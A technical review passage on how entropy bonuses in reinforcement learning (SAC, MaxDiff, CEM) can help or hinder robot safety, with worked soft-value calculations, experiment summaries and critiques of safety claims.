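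For continuous actions, an integral replaces the sum in the formula for soft value. The winning window in the good state is 0.2 wide, so at a temperature of 1 the soft values are

V(good) = ln( 0.2 e¹ + 1.8 e⁻²⁰ ) = −0.61

V(bad) = ln( 2 e⁻¹ ) = −0.31

With a discount factor of 0.99, the good state is worth −0.603 at the first choice and the bad state is worth −0.304. The bad state is worth more even though its reward is lower by 2. A policy that chooses evenly within the window has an entropy of ln 0.2 = −1.61, while one that chooses evenly from the whole range has an entropy of ln 2 = 0.69. The difference in entropy, ln 10 = 2.30, is larger than the difference in reward.

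The best policy under this objective would only mildly prefer the bad state, entering it 57% of the time. SAC, whose policy is a single bell curve, did worse. The curve settled in the middle of the half that leads to the bad state, and nearly every attempt ended with a reward of −1. In the good state, the curve also has to be much narrower than the window to keep its tails away from the −20, which lowers the entropy there and widens the gap between the two states.

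A small change reverses the agent's preference. It favours the good state if the temperature is below 0.87 (2 divided by 2.30) or if the bad outcome is worse than −1.30. These thresholds follow the paper's worked example, which does not discount the final reward. Discounting it as well changes them to 0.86 and −1.33.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that lowering the temperature never fully removes the problem, because at any temperature some bad outcome will mislead the agent. But the possible loss shrinks as the temperature falls. At a temperature of 0.2, the agent favours the bad state only if its outcome is between 0.54 and 1, so it loses at most 0.46 of reward. In general, the best maximum-entropy policy never loses more return than the temperature times the entropy it gains.

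### Adding a trap to any task

The two-choice problem may look contrived, but Zhang and colleagues prove that a designer could add a similar trap to any task with continuous actions. They call the method *entropic bifurcation extension*. It starts from a state where the agent's action determines which state comes next, and puts a new state, a kind of gate, in front of each possible next state. At a gate, one range of actions leads through to the original next state, and another range ends the attempt with a fixed reward. The soft value of a gate is

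V(gate) = α ln( w₁ exp(Q₁/α) + w₂ exp(Q₂/α) )

Here w₁ and Q₁ are the width and value of the range that leads through, and w₂ and Q₂ are the width and value of the range that ends the attempt.

An ordinary agent takes whichever range has the higher value, so the widths don't affect its choice. Its best policy stays the same as long as going through is the better option, and a small extra reward at the gate offsets the discounting from the added step. For a maximum-entropy agent, the widths change the gate's value. By adjusting the widths and final rewards, the designer can give each gate any soft value, and so make the agent choose among the original actions with any probabilities. With gates throughout the task, the best maximum-entropy policy can earn as little as the worst policy for the original task, while the best ordinary policy still earns its full return.

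The theorem shows that the damage has no general limit, but it does not show how often real tasks contain such traps. Some traps would have to be extreme. Suppose one next state is worth D more than another. To cancel this advantage without affecting an ordinary agent, the whole range of actions at the worse state's gate must be at least exp(D/α) times as wide as the range that leads through the better state's gate. For D = 10 and α = 1, the ratio is about 22,000. But machines with several motors can come close to such ratios. If a drone stays on course only if each of four rotor commands is within a particular tenth of its range, just 1 in 10,000 combinations is acceptable.

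### SAC against PPO

Zhang and colleagues then compared SAC with PPO on six simulated tasks, training each algorithm five times per task. SAC had a fixed temperature of 0.2, and PPO had no entropy bonus.

| Task | What the agent had to do | Better algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Follow a curved track at high speed | PPO |
| Quadrotor | Follow a horizontal path by setting four rotor speeds | PPO |
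| OpenCat | Walk with a small four-legged robot | PPO |
| Acrobot | Swing up and balance a two-part arm with a motor only at the elbow | SAC |
| Obstacle2D | Reach a goal behind a wall | SAC |
| Hopper | Hop forward on one leg | SAC |

SAC quickly learned to fly a simplified version of the quadrotor, in which it controlled only thrust and forward tilt. When it had to set all four rotor speeds itself, it always failed, while PPO succeeded from the same starting conditions. So SAC failed only when staying stable required more precise control.

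Entropy helped in the obstacle task. The agent received reward for getting closer to the goal, which led PPO to a spot in front of the wall. As PPO's policy became less random, it stopped trying the large sideways steps needed to get around the wall. SAC's policy stayed random enough to find them.

PPO and SAC differ in many ways besides entropy, so these scores alone do not show what caused the failures. For more direct evidence, the researchers trained an extra set of critics on SAC's stored experience, leaving the entropy bonus out of the training targets. SAC still acted on its usual soft values. The extra critics estimated each action's plain value, which counts only the reward that SAC's policy would go on to collect.

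When the vehicle was about to leave the track, the soft values were high for a broad range of commands, and SAC's policy steered further from the track. The plain values were highest for a small range of commands that would steer the vehicle back and brake, as PPO's policy did. At a similar moment in the quadrotor task, SAC applied too little thrust to stay up, while the plain values were higher for commands with more thrust from the rear rotor.

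In both cases, SAC's stored experience was good enough to identify the better command, so missing data was not the problem at those moments. But the researchers chose a few states as illustrations and do not report how often the two kinds of value disagree.

The entropy bonus may also be too small to explain the whole failure. Suppose that each of the four rotor commands ranges from −1 to 1 and that staying on course requires keeping each one within an interval a tenth as wide. Choosing uniformly from the full range would add 4 × 2.30 = 9.2 to the entropy at each step, which is worth 1.8 units of reward at a temperature of 0.2. The reward falls by 5 for each unit of distance from the target, so the extra entropy makes up for an average error of at most 0.37 units. A policy that strays much further than that on average is not optimal even under the maximum-entropy objective, so imperfect learning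 must account for part of its error.

In the hopper task, the soft values led the robot to lean further forward than the plain values would have at that stage of training. This was risky, but it led to better hopping later. Zhang and colleagues regard this as the same distortion with a good outcome. A physical robot might have to fall to learn to hop this way.

### Leaving entropy out of the values

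To test their explanation, the researchers built SAC-AdaEnt, a version of SAC with both soft and plain critics. For each state in a training batch, it draws several actions and compares their soft and plain values. The policy learns from the soft values as usual unless the two sets of values differ too much, in which case it learns from the plain ones. It then still receives a bonus for acting randomly in the current state, but no longer gains by moving towards states where it could act randomly later.

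The table gives the average return and its standard deviation. A higher return is better, so for the first two tasks a return closer to zero is better.

| Algorithm | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, temperature 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| SAC, automatic temperature | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |

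SAC-AdaEnt did better than SAC on the two tasks that need precision, the quadrotor and the vehicle, and kept most of SAC's performance on the hopper. This comparison is better evidence than the one with PPO because the rest of the algorithm stays the same. The results still vary a lot, and if each average comes from five training runs, the improvement is about two standard errors for the quadrotor and one and a half for the vehicle. Tuning SAC's temperature automatically helped the vehicle but made the quadrotor worse. It applies one temperature to every state, so it cannot remove the entropy bonus only in the states where precision matters.

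Zhang and colleagues do not propose SAC-AdaEnt as a practical algorithm, because comparing the two lists of values becomes unrealistic when there are many commands. Their measure of similarity, the cosine of the angle between the lists, is also weak because it can be close to 1 even when the lists rank the actions in opposite order. For example, the lists (−100, −101) and (−101, −100) have a similarity of 0.99995.

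Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022) had already questioned the use of entropy in value estimates in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* They trained an agent to walk along a row of five squares, with a penalty of 0.05 for each step until it reached the last square, where the attempt ended. At a temperature of 0.2, acting randomly earned an entropy bonus of about 0.14 per step, more than the penalty. The agent therefore did better by never finishing, and SAC made hardly any progress.

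On a simulated two-legged walker, SAC learned to do the splits and stay there without moving forward. A fall would have ended the attempt with a penalty of 100, but in this position the robot could keep collecting the entropy bonus. The automatic adjustment eventually reduced the temperature, but the policy took a long time to recover.

Yu and colleagues recommend removing entropy from the value estimates in every state and keeping only the bonus for the current choice. Across a wide range of control tasks, this simpler version, SACLite, performed about as well as SAC or better, and was about as robust to disturbances. SACLite does not favour states that offer more options later, so its robustness probably comes from practice with noisy commands, which bears on the question left open by the Minitaur. The evidence from the pendulum still holds, since high fixed temperatures gave future entropy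 more weight there.

### Why the same bonus can protect or mislead

Massiani and colleagues found that entropy keeps a policy away from failure, but Zhang and colleagues found that it can lead a policy there. Both results follow from the formula for soft value, which sums a weight of exp(Q/α) over the available actions. If the penalty for failure is much larger than the temperature α, actions that lead to failure have almost no weight, and a state where every action fails has a very low value. If the penalty is small, those actions keep much of their weight. A state where the robot is free to take any action because failure is unavoidable may then have a higher value than one where it has to choose its actions carefully.

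In the two-choice problem, the penalty is 20 for missing the window in the good state but only 1 for certain failure in the bad state. If both penalties were 20, the soft value of the bad state would drop to −19.3 and the agent would avoid it. If both were 1, the good state would have a soft value of 0.19 and the bad state −0.31, so the agent would again prefer the good state. With equal penalties, the good state can never be worse, because it has the same penalty for failure plus a chance of success. At a temperature of 1, and with the bad state's penalty kept at 1, the agent prefers the bad state only when the penalty for a miss exceeds 2.24.

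Equal penalties may not be enough if failure takes time. Suppose a robot has lost its balance and will hit the ground in half a second, or 25 steps. Until then, it can send its motors any command. With one motor and a temperature of 1, it collects 51 more in entropy bonuses than a robot that has to keep its commands within a tenth of their range. Because discounting also shrinks the penalty for the fall to 78%, the penalty would have to be about 66 to cancel the extra bonus.

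The narrower the route to success, the lower the bad state's reward must be for the agent to avoid it. The table shows the highest reward at which the agent avoids the bad state, if success still earns 1 and a miss is penalized so heavily that its weight is negligible.

| Share of commands that succeed | α = 0.2 | α = 1 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.54 | −1.3 | −8.2 |
| 1% | 0.08 | −3.6 | −17.4 |
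| 0.01%, or a tenth of the range for each of four commands | −0.84 | −8.2 | −35.8 |

This helps explain the experiments. The reward formulas for the vehicle and the quadrotor penalize leaving the path or tilting, but have no separate penalty for losing control. In the obstacle task, where SAC did well, the penalty for hitting the wall was 200. The acrobot fits the explanation less well, because SAC did better than PPO even though balancing the acrobot takes precise commands and its reward has no failure penalty.

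A heavy penalty keeps a policy away from failure but does not make it complete its task. The walker doing the splits and the hopper policies that stood still all avoided the penalty for falling. Massiani and colleagues warn that too high a temperature can prevent a policy from finishing a task if every route to the goal is risky. If the robot can stand safely, this only wastes a training run. But a fast vehicle or a drone in flight may have no position where random commands are safe, so the same preference for randomness could cause a crash.

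### SAC on walking humanoids

Zhang and colleagues note that most recent work on robot control still relied on methods like PPO. Newer results show that SAC can also train precise, unstable machines well, at least in simulation. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, used a modified SAC to train two humanoids to walk on rough ground under random pushes. The modified SAC learned faster than PPO and did slightly better in several walking tests than a modified TD3, which has no entropy bonus. *Bridging the Gap* reports that its modified SAC matched PPO on four-legged robots and outperformed it on humanoids. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap between Large-Scale Pretraining and Efficient Finetuning*, trained a SAC policy in simulation and then ran it on a real humanoid.

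*FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of SAC on more than 60 simulated tasks. This version was about level with PPO on grippers and four-legged robots, and its lead was largest on humanoids and robotic hands, which have more motors. If narrow routes were the only factor, SAC should do worse as the number of motors grows. One possible reason it doesn't is that walking does not require every joint to be precise at the same time. This version of SAC also has larger networks and other changes, so entropy may not be what gives it the advantage.

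Their settings also limit the influence of entropy, especially early in training. Both Seo and colleagues and *Bridging the Gap* start with a temperature of 0.001, while the original SAC code starts at 1. Seo and colleagues also cap the spread of the policy, because a high starting temperature combined with a wide spread sometimes made training unstable. For the humanoids in *Bridging the Gap*, the penalty for a fall cancels the reward from 200 steps of perfect speed control. Entropy should not lead a policy into failure when the penalty is heavy and the temperature is low. However, the algorithm adjusts the temperature during training, so the starting value does not show how strong the bonus later became.

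*Bridging the Gap* still calls it an open question when entropy helps and when it hurts. A direct test would be to train SAC on the quadrotor Zhang and colleagues used, with a starting temperature of 0.001 and a heavy penalty for crashing. If SAC still failed to stay on the path, the narrow route would be a problem even under these conditions.

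## Diverse states instead of diverse actions: maximum diffusion learning

SAC rewards a robot for varied commands, but these do not always produce varied experience. A two-legged robot that moves its joints at random soon falls over, then collects data mainly about lying on the floor. *Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning* (Berrueta, Pinosky and Murphey, 2023) argues that exploration should aim directly at variety in the states a robot passes through. The paper proves that a robot using its method, MaxDiff, can learn in a single attempt without being reset. The proof assumes that no state is irreversible, so it does not cover a robot that can fall and never get up.

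### Why random commands can produce repetitive data

Most machine-learning methods assume *independent* data, in which knowing one example doesn't help predict the next. A robot's successive readings are not independent, because a fiftieth of a second after any reading the robot is in nearly the same place and moving at nearly the same speed. SAC breaks up the sequence by drawing its training batches at random from the replay buffer, but this cannot add states that the robot never visited.

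*Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (Sun, Bilaloglu and colleagues, 2026), a review that Murphey co-authored, uses a guessing game to show why the choice of data matters. A rectangle is hidden in a square. The learner can test any point, but learns only whether it is inside the rectangle. It then draws the smallest rectangle that contains all the points found to be inside. If the tests form an even 10-by-10 grid, each side of the guess is off by at most one grid cell. If the 100 tests instead lay along one short path, as a robot's successive states do, the guess could be far too small.

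Testing a point outside the rectangle does no harm in this game. If the rectangle represented the lean angles from which a robot can recover, the robot would fall every time it tested a point outside.

The variety of states that random commands produce depends on *controllability*, the ability to get from any state to any other with some sequence of commands. A robot can be controllable in principle and still respond so weakly in one direction that random commands hardly move it that way. Berrueta and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated point mass that has to travel from (−1, −1) to the origin. A parameter β sets how easily the mass moves along the x-axis. At β = 1 it moves as easily along the x-axis as along the y-axis, and at β = 0 it cannot move along the x-axis at all.

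Suppose that β multiplies the sideways acceleration. At β = 0.001, a constant push of strength 1 moves the mass one unit sideways in about 45 seconds, or 450 steps. Random pushes of the same typical strength, redrawn at every step, typically move it only 0.055 units in that time, because they mostly cancel out. The agent can reach the goal, but is very unlikely to do so if it explores with fresh noise at every step. The action entropy is the same at every value of β, so an entropy bonus for actions does not reflect this difficulty.

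For linear systems, the link between controllability and exploration is exact. The spread of states that random commands produce equals the *controllability Gramian*, a matrix engineers use to measure the energy needed to move a system in each direction.

### From varied paths to diffusion

Berrueta and colleagues first leave rewards aside and ask which way of moving gives the most varied paths. They measure variety by the entropy of the distribution over whole paths, not over single actions. With no restrictions, the best strategy would be to jump to a random state at every moment. This would give independent data, but a physical robot cannot jump between states this way.

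They therefore add a restriction. Near each state x, the fluctuations in the robot's velocity must match a finite matrix C(x). This matrix measures how widely, and in which directions, the robot's state varies in the short period after it passes through x. Among all the path distributions that meet the restriction, the one with the highest entropy is

P(path) ∝ exp( −½ ∫ ẋᵀ C(x)⁻¹ ẋ dt )

where ẋ is the rate at which the state changes. Fast changes are unlikely, especially in directions where C is small. Physicists use the same formula for diffusion, the random wandering of a grain of pollen in water. Over one short step, the next state has a bell-shaped distribution centred on the present state, with C(x) as its covariance.

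Diffusion here means that the robot's state wanders at random, though the motor commands behind it can be steady. The point mass, for example, spreads out sideways only if its pushes are sustained. In another simulation, Berrueta and colleagues had a one-legged hopper explore along a line. Over short times its momentum carried it in one direction, and over longer times its squared distance from the start grew in proportion to time, as it does for a diffusing particle.

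A robot does not diffuse this widely by itself, so the agent receives a bonus for it. The objective that Berrueta and colleagues used in their learning experiments is

maximise E[ Σₜ ( r(sₜ,aₜ) + (α/2) log det C(sₜ) ) ]

The determinant det C measures the volume over which nearby states spread. Half its logarithm is, apart from a constant, the entropy of a Gaussian distribution. So α is still a temperature, but it now weights the entropy of the robot's movements instead of its actions.

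The bonus grows with the logarithm of the spread, so a given increase in spread adds more in a direction the robot has explored little. If a robot's position varies independently along two axes, doubling the spread along either one adds 0.69α to the bonus. Going from a spread of 0.01 to 0.02 in the weak direction adds as much as going from 1 to 2 in the strong one. The bonus therefore rewards the point mass for pushing steadily sideways, even when the first pushes barely move it.

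If the state cannot vary in some direction, the determinant is 0 and its logarithm is minus infinity. The researchers avoided this by choosing which coordinates the bonus covered. A simulated ant in their tests has 29 state variables, but its bonus covered only three or four, such as its position on the ground. An engineer who uses MaxDiff therefore still has to decide which kinds of variety are useful.

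Berrueta and colleagues present ordinary maximum-entropy learning as a special case of their method that applies when an agent is *fully controllable*, meaning that from every state, some policy can produce any desired probabilities for the next state. This is a much stronger condition than controllability. An agent on an open grid comes close to meeting it, because each of its four moves leads to a different neighbouring square, so choosing evenly among the moves spreads the agent evenly over those squares. If walls blocked three of the moves, leaving the agent where it was, choosing evenly would still give an action entropy of 1.39, but the entropy of the next state would be only 0.56.

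### What the guarantees require

An ideal diffusion can reach any state from any other, so it is ergodic, and one long run has the same statistics as many separate runs. Moldovan and Abbeel used "ergodic" to describe environments, but here it describes how a robot moves under a particular policy.

Berrueta and colleagues derive two guarantees from this property. Both apply to any algorithm that, with high probability and a manageable amount of data, finds a nearly optimal policy for the MaxDiff objective. Such an algorithm eventually performs equally well whatever state it starts from and whatever random numbers it draws. It also eventually performs as well in a single uninterrupted run as on average over many runs with resets.

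"Eventually" means in the limit of an endless run. The theorems give no bound on how long learning takes or how many failures happen on the way. The proofs also assume that a nearly optimal policy makes the robot move almost exactly like the ideal diffusion. If a robot's body cannot move that way, even its best policy may be far from the ideal, and the guarantees do not apply. On their project page, Berrueta, Pinosky and Murphey write that both guarantees hold "as long as" the agents remain ergodic.

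The larger difficulty for safe exploration is that the ideal diffusion gives every state, including failure states, a probability above zero. A penalty makes failure states rarer but never rules them out. In an endless run, the robot would enter them repeatedly, and ergodicity only ensures that it would also leave them. This may be acceptable for a robot that tips over and can get back up, but not for one that collides with people.

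The guarantees also hold only if the robot's mechanics stay the same. Sun and colleagues list wear, shifting loads and changing terrain among the reasons a robot's data change over time. Data from a long run on worn gears have different statistics from data from many short runs on new ones.

### A point mass and a swimmer

The researchers built MaxDiff by adding their bonus to an existing planner, NN-MPPI, which trains neural networks to predict the next state and the reward. At each step, the planner uses these networks to simulate 500 or 1,000 random command sequences and favours those with the best predicted results. NN-MPPI is itself a maximum-entropy method. The two planners differ only in the bonus, so a difference in their results is good evidence about its effect. A comparison with SAC is harder to interpret because SAC does not learn to predict the next state.

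For the point mass, the researchers trained ten policies with each method at β = 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and tested each policy 100 times. With β = 1, all three methods reached the goal. NN-MPPI and SAC got worse as β fell, and at 0.001 only MaxDiff could still do the task.

The reported P-values are below 0.001 at every β, but they overstate the evidence because the test treated all 1,000 results for each method as independent, although they came from only ten trained policies. The complete failure of the other two methods at β = 0.001 is more convincing.

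The next test used a simulated swimmer made of three rigid links, with a motor at each of its two joints. It was rewarded for moving forward quickly through a thick fluid. The test covered seven temperatures between 1 and 1,000, with ten training runs, or *seeds*, at each. Returns rose until α reached about 100 and then collapsed, because the swimmer gained more from moving at random than from swimming forward. The same effect appeared when a simulated car had to settle at the lowest point of a bowl-shaped cost. With α = 1 the car wavered slightly around that point, and with α = 100 it drove about violently.

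According to the theory, too high a temperature also stops the process from being ergodic, so the guarantees no longer hold. Berrueta and colleagues write that this threshold is generally hard to predict. They used a temperature of 100 for the swimmer when it learned with resets, and values from 5 to 50 in their other learning experiments. Engineers would have to find a suitable value by trial and error, which SAC avoids by setting its temperature automatically. The search on the swimmer took 70 runs of a million steps each. At 50 steps a second, a physical robot would have to move continuously for 16 days to complete the same search.

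To compare the methods on a task that all of them could solve, the researchers reduced the mass of the swimmer's tail to a tenth, which makes the swimmer easier to control. SAC still struggled after a million steps. NN-MPPI did well on average, but its results varied widely between the ten runs. MaxDiff's results were nearly identical in every run.

This consistency could be valuable on hardware, where a team may be able to do only one training run. However, it is consistency in the return, and ten runs can end with equally good policies after very different numbers of failures. The swimmer cannot fail, so this experiment doesn't show whether the number of failures would also be consistent.

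### Practising on an easier body

The researchers also trained each method on one version of the swimmer and tested it on the other, without further learning. Only MaxDiff learned to swim usefully with the heavy tail.

When policies trained with the heavy tail switched to the light one, which should have been easier, MaxDiff improved but NN-MPPI and SAC did worse. MaxDiff also did better on the heavy-tailed swimmer after training with the light tail than after training with the heavy one. Berrueta and colleagues attribute this partly to the light-tailed swimmer being easier to control, which lets it explore more widely and collect more varied data.

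If the result carried over to physical robots, a robot could explore in an easier configuration, such as without its load, before moving to a harder one. But the two swimmers differ only in the mass of one link, and neither can break or fall. A legged robot that practised without a load might learn a gait that tips it over once it carries one.

### One uninterrupted attempt

In most simulated experiments, the agent starts again after a fall or a fixed number of steps. Besides saving time, these resets return the agent to a good position and vary the conditions it learns from. The researchers removed the resets and let each agent learn for a million steps in one continuous attempt, which at 50 steps a second would last five and a half hours.

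In this setting, the swimmer learned about as well with MaxDiff as it had with resets, and its results again varied little between runs. MaxDiff also did better than NN-MPPI and SAC. The swimmer suits the theory because it has no irreversible states. Even a poor sequence of commands only moves it elsewhere in the fluid.

The researchers had to choose a temperature before the attempt began, and used 50. If a robot truly had only one attempt, they could not try several values first. The theorem covers the learning, but not the choice of temperature, which the learning depends on.

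### The ant that cannot turn back over

The ant is a simulated four-legged robot with eight motors, and it can flip onto its back. Berrueta and colleagues treat this as an irreversible state. They point out that real robots can also enter irreversible states, for example by breaking during learning, and that safety methods could in principle prevent this. They deliberately left such methods out to show what happens when ergodicity fails.

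Their version of the task also did not directly reward the ant for staying upright. The standard reward includes a bonus for a healthy posture and penalties for large commands and hard contacts. The researchers set all of these to zero, so the ant earned reward only for moving forward. In the runs with resets, an attempt ended once the ant had been upside down for a second. In the uninterrupted runs, the simulation continued even if the ant flipped over.

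MaxDiff still travelled further in a single attempt than NN-MPPI and SAC did. But its results varied more between runs than they had for the swimmer, as the researchers expected once the guarantees no longer held. With resets, MaxDiff beat SAC but did no better than NN-MPPI (P = 0.83), so the new bonus made no measurable difference there. The paper reports the ants' returns and distances but not how many flipped, which matters most for safety.

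The bonus could make the ant either more or less likely to flip over. It rewards movement over a wide area, and a robot that moves more vigorously has more chances to tip over. But an ant on its back hardly moves, so its bonus is small. If lying upside down cut the spread of the ant's position to a hundredth along both horizontal axes, the bonus would fall by 9.2α, or 138 per step at the paper's temperature of 15. An agent that could foresee this would have a strong reason to stay upright, much as the agent of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues avoided running out of energy.

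However, the ant has to learn to foresee it. Its planner predicts the future with neural networks that start out untrained, and they get their clearest data about lying upside down when the ant is in that position. With resets, the ant can use that experience in its next attempt, but in a single attempt the experience comes too late to be useful.

Results from a simulated half-cheetah, which runs in a vertical plane on two legs, complicate the explanation. The half-cheetah can also flip over irreversibly, yet MaxDiff outperformed both other methods on it, with and without resets, and with much less variation between runs. So an irreversible state does not always make results erratic. It probably also matters how often the agents enter that state and how much they can still do there, but the paper does not measure either.

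### The claim of safer robots

*This algorithm makes robots perform better*, Northwestern University's press release for the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in May 2024, claims that the method could significantly improve the safety of robots such as self-driving cars and delivery drones. It also says that the researchers had tested the algorithm only on simulated robots. They had built a physical robot, NoodleBot, for future tests. *New Approach May Make More Reliable and Safe Robots*, an article from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, also describes robots that learn "reliably and safely". It adds that the results so far came from a purely academic benchmark, and that Murphey planned trials on experimental machines over the next couple of years.

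The experiments support the claim of reliability much better than the claim of safety, because they measured return, distance and variation between runs, but not falls, collisions or strain on the motors. A method that gives nearly the same result in every run could make a trained robot more predictable. This would improve safety after training, provided that the result is good and the robot survives training.

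The release also says that robots using MaxDiff often succeeded in a single attempt, "getting it right the first time". In the paper, a single attempt is a million steps of trial and error without a reset, and the robot can make any number of mistakes as long as it can recover from them. Murphey says in the same release that one failure in robotics could be catastrophic, which is the kind of failure the theory excludes.

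Sun and colleagues review the wider research on ergodic motion, including *ergodic control*, a related technique in which a designer specifies how much time a robot should spend in each area and an algorithm plans a path to match. According to the review, engineers have used it in environmental monitoring, object handling and work alongside people. These uses show that ergodic motion is practical for covering an area. They are weaker evidence about MaxDiff, because a robot that already knows how to move can follow a coverage plan without first learning by falling. Murphey also co-wrote the review, so it is not an independent assessment.

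### Diffusion inside a barrier

Berrueta and colleagues combined diffusion with a safety method in one demonstration, which involved no reinforcement learning. The one-legged hopper had to explore an N-shaped room without falling or passing through the walls. The researchers used *control barrier functions*, formulas that measure how far a system is from a forbidden region and limit any command that would bring it closer too quickly. The hopper explored the room within these limits, and in a second test five hoppers explored the floor plan of a house together. The researchers did not need to change the diffusion method to add these limits.

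The barriers made up for what the diffusion bonus lacks by keeping the hopper away from states it could not leave. But the researchers had the exact equations of the hopper's motion, so they could work out in advance which commands were dangerous. The ant had no such equations and had to learn how its body moved. A barrier against flipping requires knowing which movements lead to a flip, and an ant that starts from nothing has not yet learned this when it most needs the barrier.

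## Maximising coverage under a safety limit

An agent like the simulated ant, which lacks the equations for a barrier, can still learn what is dangerous if a signal marks each unsafe event as it happens. In *CEM* (constrained entropy maximisation), Yang and Spaan (2023) gave their agent this signal but no task. The agent had to spread its visits over as many states as possible while keeping the average number of unsafe events per episode under a limit. They wanted a policy that explores safely and could later help a robot learn whatever task its engineers chose.

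### A price for unsafe events

A *constrained Markov decision process* adds a cost for each step and a limit d on the expected total cost to the usual model of states, actions and rewards. The cost is typically 1 if something unsafe happens and 0 otherwise. The best policy is the one with the highest return among those that stay within the limit. Engineers therefore decide how many collisions to accept, rather than how much reward a collision is worth, as they would with a fixed penalty.

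Most algorithms turn the limit back into a price, but adjust the price as they learn. The policy maximises

objective − λ ( average cost − d )

and after each round of learning the algorithm updates the price λ, called the *Lagrange multiplier*:

λ ← max( 0, λ + η ( average cost − d ) )

The constant η sets how fast the penalty weight changes. SAC uses the same mathematics to control entropy (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Once learning settles, either the penalty weight is zero or the average cost is exactly at the limit. So if unsafe states are worth visiting, the best policy visits them until its average cost reaches the limit.

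The penalty weight can rise much faster than it can fall. In one of Yang and Spaan's tests, an episode lasted 500 steps, the limit was 25 and η was 0.01. The weight would rise by 4.75 in a round where every step was unsafe, but fall by only 0.25 in a round where none were. A few early rounds with many unsafe steps can therefore keep the weight high long after the agent has become safe, and a stricter limit makes it fall more slowly.

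*Constrained policy optimisation* (CPO), which Achiam, Held and colleagues introduced in 2017, estimates in each round how a small change to the policy would affect return and cost. It then looks for the change that raises return most while keeping cost within the limit, without carrying over a penalty weight from the previous round. A *trust region*, a cap on how much the policy may change at once, keeps the estimates reasonably accurate. If no change within the trust region meets the cost limit, CPO ignores return for that round and only reduces cost.

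### Measuring coverage

When an agent has no task, its objective is coverage. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, credit Hazan and colleagues (2019) with the idea of choosing the policy whose visits have the highest entropy. This objective depends on where the agent spends its time over a whole episode, whereas maximum diffusion rewards how widely the state varies from one moment to the next.

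An ordinary reward cannot express the goal of maximising coverage. Suppose a robot can visit two rooms. If each room has a fixed reward, the best policy stays in the room with the higher reward. If the reward shrinks as a room becomes familiar, the policy keeps switching rooms during training, but the final policy may visit only one. State entropy depends on the whole distribution of visits and is highest for a policy that divides its time equally between the rooms.

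When the state consists of many continuous numbers, an agent almost never visits exactly the same state twice, so counting visits is useless. CEM uses distances instead. It records N states and finds the distance from each one to its k-th nearest neighbour. A state far from its neighbours lies in a region the agent rarely visits, so it counts as novel. Apart from a constant, this kind of estimate is

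H ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ ln( N Vᵢ / k )

where Vᵢ is the volume of a ball around state i that just reaches the k-th neighbour. If an agent on a flat floor spreads out twice as far in both directions, each Vᵢ becomes four times as large and the estimate rises by ln 4 = 1.39.

This estimate treats all the numbers in the state alike. Some of these numbers may matter more for the task than others, as Yang (2023) notes in *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral dissertation that includes CEM. The estimate also assumes that states are independent, although successive states in an episode are closely related. Yang and Spaan found that the estimate worked well enough with a large k and many episodes.

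### Exploring with CEM

CEM combines the entropy estimate with an adjustable weight on safety cost. In each round, the agent collects a batch of episodes, updates the weight and then changes its policy to increase entropy minus the weighted cost. It ends the policy update once the distribution of visited states has shifted by a set amount, because the recorded states are then a poor guide to where the new policy would go.

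The limit applies to undiscounted cost. Yang and Spaan give the example of an electric vehicle, whose battery has a fixed capacity no matter when the car uses the energy. But undiscounted totals vary so much between episodes that learning from them directly is unstable. CEM therefore uses discounted costs to decide how to change the policy and undiscounted totals to set the penalty on cost.

They tested CEM in five simulated environments, with ten runs in each:

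| Environment | Numbers in the state | Unsafe event | Cost limit | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BasicNav | 2 | Entering a hazard in the centre | 10 | 1,200 |
| MountainCar | 2 | Driving too far left | 0.5 | 400 |
| CartPole | 4 | Moving the cart out of its region | 5 | 300 |
| PointGoal | 36 | Entering a hazard | 25 | 500 |
| CarButton | 56 | Hitting hazards, moving obstacles or the wrong button | 25 | 500 |

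They compared it with three other methods. The first, MEPOL, maximises state entropy without regard to safety. The second was the version of SAC that Ha and colleagues used on the Minitaur, without its task reward. It has a cost limit and a bonus for action entropy. The third was the same as the second, but with an added reward for being far from previously visited states.

MEPOL explored widely in every environment but exceeded the cost limits. Both versions of SAC became safe. They increased state entropy considerably in MountainCar and CartPole but explored poorly in the other three environments. The extra reward for distant states generally helped, though the agents still left much of the safe area unvisited, especially in BasicNav and CartPole. Only CEM ended with both wide coverage and a cost within the limit.

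CEM's agent had to learn to be safe, so it was not always safe during training. Yang assumes that training takes place somewhere unsafe events are acceptable, such as a laboratory. Yang and Spaan plot the average cost for each round but do not give the total number of violations. Further tests in BasicNav showed that small policy changes made the agent very slow to become safe, while large ones could suddenly ruin its exploration. Longer episodes also made the safety limit harder to meet.

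### What a limit on an average permits

*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) combines an entropy bonus with a cost limit of 0.1, which it describes as strict. If the cost counts falls, an average of 0.1 per episode allows 100 falls in 1,000 episodes. If each fall destroyed the robot and the risk were the same in every episode, the robot would have a 35% chance of surviving ten.

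The limits in CEM's harder environments are much looser. In PointGoal, an agent may spend 25 of the 500 steps in each episode in a hazard. Training took 500 rounds, so with 20 episodes per round, an agent that stayed exactly at the limit throughout would take 250,000 unsafe steps.

Maximising state entropy also encourages the agent to use this allowance. If the hazard in BasicNav covered a tenth of the floor, an agent that spread its visits evenly would spend 120 of its 1,200 steps there. The limit cuts this to 10. If the agent can move freely, the policy with the highest entropy uses all 10, because the first visits to an unvisited region add the most entropy. Using them all may be acceptable if the hazard is a patch of rough ground, but not if it is a staircase.

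An average also hides how the cost varies between episodes. An agent in PointGoal would stay within its limit whether it had 25 unsafe steps in every episode, or none in 19 episodes and 500 in the twentieth. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) distinguishes these cases by averaging only the worst episodes. For the worst tenth of episodes, CVaR is 25 in the first case and 250 in the second.

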